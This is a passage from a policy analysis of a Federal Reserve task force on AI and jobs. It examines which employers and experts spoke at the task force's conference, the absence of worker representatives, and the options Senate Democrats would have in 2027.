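| Other employers | Michael Senske (Pearson Packaging Systems), Erik Wexler (Providence, a nonprofit health system) | 2 |
| University and research leaders | Nick Bloom and Jonathan Levin (Stanford), Dan Huttenlocher (MIT), Cecilia Rouse (Brookings Institution) | 4 |
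| Company economist | Svenja Gudell (Indeed, a jobs website) | 1 |
| Head of a workforce nonprofit | Gina Raimondo (RAISE US) | 1 |
| Union or other worker organization | None | 0 |

The employers and experts varied widely, though "other employers" is a generous label for Senske, whose company makes machines that pack and seal boxes, and Liefer, whose company makes robots that sort parcels. Both men could describe what happens when a warehouse buys their equipment, and a warehouse worker on the same panel could have said whether their descriptions were accurate.

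Attendance was by invitation, although anyone could watch the livestream. Reuters reported that the small audience included Cook, venture capitalists, money managers, philanthropists, chief executives and economists. A union official may have attended, but the organizers did not list one as a speaker.

Only one of the task force's three leaders spoke. Sharma was not on the program. Jones was in the audience but stayed silent because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Andreessen, whom Brown cites. This reason is plausible because companies usually restrict what their employees say in public before a share sale. It also shows that financial ties can cause problems other than bias, since the only economist among the leaders could not speak at the task force's one scheduled public event.

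Warsh's defenders could still argue that the program covered workers well. Rouse is a labor economist who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, so she fits one of the descriptions Smith gave in July. Gudell's company has data on which jobs employers advertise and stop advertising, which is valuable if AI is mainly reducing hiring. Wexler runs hospitals and clinics with more than 100,000 employees, many of them nurses and clerical staff.

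Bloom may have been the most useful choice. He helps run a large monthly survey of Americans about working from home and other work arrangements, as well as research on how executives expect their companies to change. He therefore knows how to collect answers from thousands of workers, and a single union witness could not provide those. On several questions that matter to the FOMC, such as how many young people AI has kept out of work, Bloom, Rouse and Gudell were probably better witnesses than a union president would have been. But they were not workers' representatives, because none of them answers to workers.

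Testimony can achieve little, as the schedule shows. The four panelists and the moderator on Rouse's panel shared 45 minutes, or about nine minutes each. A union official on that panel would have had time for one or two good examples and perhaps an answer to a question. She would have had no right to see what the task force concluded from her testimony.

### What the Fed heard about workers

At the conference, executives gave the most specific accounts of work. Levchin told Warsh that AI had made engineers at Affirm, a consumer lender, five times more productive and had cut the cost of developing a new feature by 80 percent. These are largely the same claim, because five times the output from the same engineers means one-fifth of the labor cost per feature. At that rate, Affirm would need all its current engineers to build five times as many features, but fewer than half of them to build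 twice as many.

Collison said the number of new businesses starting each week on Stripe, a payments company, had doubled in a year. This may not increase total hiring, because Brown also reported that startups may be able to grow faster with fewer employees. If twice as many companies start and each hires half as many people, total hiring doesn't change. The Fed would need employment figures for the new companies as well as a count of them.

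Wexler said that tools for transcribing patients' appointments saved some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day, and that one doctor called this "life-changing". That remark, relayed by the doctor's chief executive, was the closest thing to an employee's account in Brown's report of the event. Some hospitals pay medical scribes to take the same notes. A scribe might have given the task force a less favorable account of the tools, and nurses could have said whether doctors used the extra time to spend longer with each patient or to see more patients.

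Warsh raised some of the questions a worker representative would want on the agenda. He opened with the staff's scenarios, one of which included job losses. According to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026), a summary of a CNBC program, he asked whether the benefits of AI would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital. He also asked about AI's effects over the next six, 12 and 18 months. But Andreessen mostly discussed regulation, which he thinks will limit both job losses and growth.

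Raimondo, a Democrat who was President Biden's commerce secretary, shared the final session with him. Her nonprofit, RAISE US, is meant to help workers adjust to an economy that uses AI. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes plans to test new incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy their employees, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. RAISE US plans to judge its programs by whether workers find and keep good jobs.

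In the remarks EconoTimes summarizes, Raimondo spoke about workers mainly in connection with data centers. She said voters had chosen restrictions in 52 of 53 local ballot proposals on data centers in the midterm elections, although the centers could bring communities jobs, tax revenue and investment. She wanted more time to negotiate terms that might prevent a stronger backlash. It is unclear from the article whether she said this on stage at the Fed. An electricians' union might have agreed with all of it, but a union of call center workers would probably have raised a different issue first.

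Two days later, at Harvard, she spoke much more directly about unemployment. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026) reports that she wanted to get the country through the transition without "sky-high destabilizing unemployment" and had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act before a crisis. She suggested that entry-level jobs could be hit especially hard. She said RAISE US had raised about $750 million and would help pay for a year of service in Maryland for entry-level workers in fields such as health care and teaching.

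Her cofounder, the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, warned the same audience not to misread statistics suggesting full employment. He thought they hid AI's effects, which is possible if companies are mainly hiring fewer people.

Raimondo advocates helping workers, and her place on the program weakens any claim that the Fed ignored the subject. But she does not represent workers in the sense the senators meant. Workers do not choose her, and The Rockefeller Foundation names AI and technology companies among the groups that joined to launch her organization. Even a lenient rule about financial ties would require her to disclose how much of the organization's money came from those companies.

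The conference therefore did more to fulfill Warsh's July promise about employers than his promise about affected workers. Seven of the 13 speakers ran companies, invested in them or, in Wexler's case, ran a hospital system. No speaker represented the workers who would have to change jobs, learn the tools or be monitored. The task force may have met with these workers privately, or planned to, but neither the Fed nor any union is known to have announced such a meeting.

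### Where the request stood in early December

The Fed's last known comment on the letter came in August, when a spokesperson told FedScoop that the Fed planned to reply. No reply had become public by early December. The Fed may have replied privately, but the senators made their request publicly, and a private reply that changed nothing would not have met it.

Warsh had not announced a new leader either. On the day of the conference, more than three months after the senators wrote, Mint reported that the task force still had three members. It had not published any findings, so Warsh could technically still meet the senators' condition that he add people before it made recommendations.

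It was mostly too late to influence the questions. Andreessen previewed his contribution to the report at the conference, according to Brown, and the report was due by the end of the year, though Warsh had cautioned in October that some of the five task forces might miss that deadline. A new member who joined in December could object to a draft but would probably be too late to commission research. With only weeks left, sending the draft to worker groups for comment was more practical than finding, vetting and briefing a fourth leader.

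### What a Democratic Senate could do

The senators' position will improve in January 2027. Democrats won control of the Senate in the November midterms and could hold as many as 56 of its 100 seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote the letter on 19 November to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. Van Hollen was one of the six who signed the letter to Warsh. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee and next in line to chair the committee.

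The chair of a committee decides what its hearings are about and invites most of the witnesses. When Warsh presents his next report to Congress, probably in February, Democrats could follow his testimony with a panel of union officials, displaced workers and labor economists. They could also invite Andreessen, Jones and Sharma to explain how they chose their questions and disclose what they own. If any refused, the majority could vote for a subpoena. The committee could also subpoena documents about how Warsh selected the leaders and whether they asked for ethics advice.

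A hearing would put workers' accounts in a public record that the Fed's staff and the other 18 officials on the FOMC could read, though it would not put a worker on the task force. If the task force misses its deadline, senators could hold the hearing before it reports, and Warsh would find it awkward to publish a report that ignored the testimony. If the task force finishes on time, its work will be done just before Democrats take over the committee. They could then criticize the findings or ask the Fed to consult workers before acting on them, but it would be too late to change who wrote them.

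Confirmations give the majority more leverage. The Senate can reject a nominee to the Board of Governors by a simple majority, so 56 Democrats would not need Republican votes. Philip Jefferson's four-year term as vice chair ends in September 2027, and one of the seven governors' terms ends in January 2028. Democrats could ask every nominee to commit to regular meetings with worker groups. They can't use a confirmation vote against Warsh, whose term as chair runs until 2030.

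Using that power to win a place on a temporary advisory panel would be disproportionate, especially if it left the Board short of members. It would also be an indirect way to influence Warsh, because the president chooses the nominees and may not care whom the chair asks for advice. A modest commitment at a confirmation hearing is more realistic and would last longer than a task force that expects to finish within months.

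Congress could go further by passing a law that ends the Fed's exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires a worker representative on any Fed panel that studies employment, or creates a labor council to match the bankers' Federal Advisory Council. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. The House would also have to pass the bill, and President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. The task force will almost certainly finish long before any such law could take effect.

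Hickenlooper's letter suggests that Democrats will also have other priorities. He asked the next majority leader for a plan to regulate AI, including outside evaluation of AI systems and protection against cyberattacks and biological risks. He wrote about young people losing entry-level jobs but did not mention the Fed. His proposed select committee on AI could still help the six senators, because it could take testimony from workers without waiting for Warsh to invite them.

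The Fed's independence sets a further limit. Many economists think central banks control inflation better when politicians can't order them to cut interest rates before an election. For a similar reason, Congress has barred the GAO from auditing the Fed's deliberations and decisions on monetary policy. If senators demanded the task force's internal drafts, the Fed would probably resist on the same grounds, particularly if they contained confidential staff forecasts.

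Asking who advises the Fed is much less intrusive than telling it where to set rates. Since 1977, Congress has required the Fed to consider labor when choosing Reserve Bank directors, and the Fed has kept control of interest rates. But a requirement to appoint particular people could become a problem if each new majority used it to reward its supporters. Republicans could respond to a seat for the AFL-CIO by adding one for cryptocurrency investors, which would balance the panel between the parties' allies without making it better informed about work.

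Warsh could avoid that fight by inviting worker representatives himself. The Fed did something similar in 2019, when it put a union president on the program and left the FOMC to judge the testimony. The Fed's independence did not prevent Warsh from doing the same in San Francisco.
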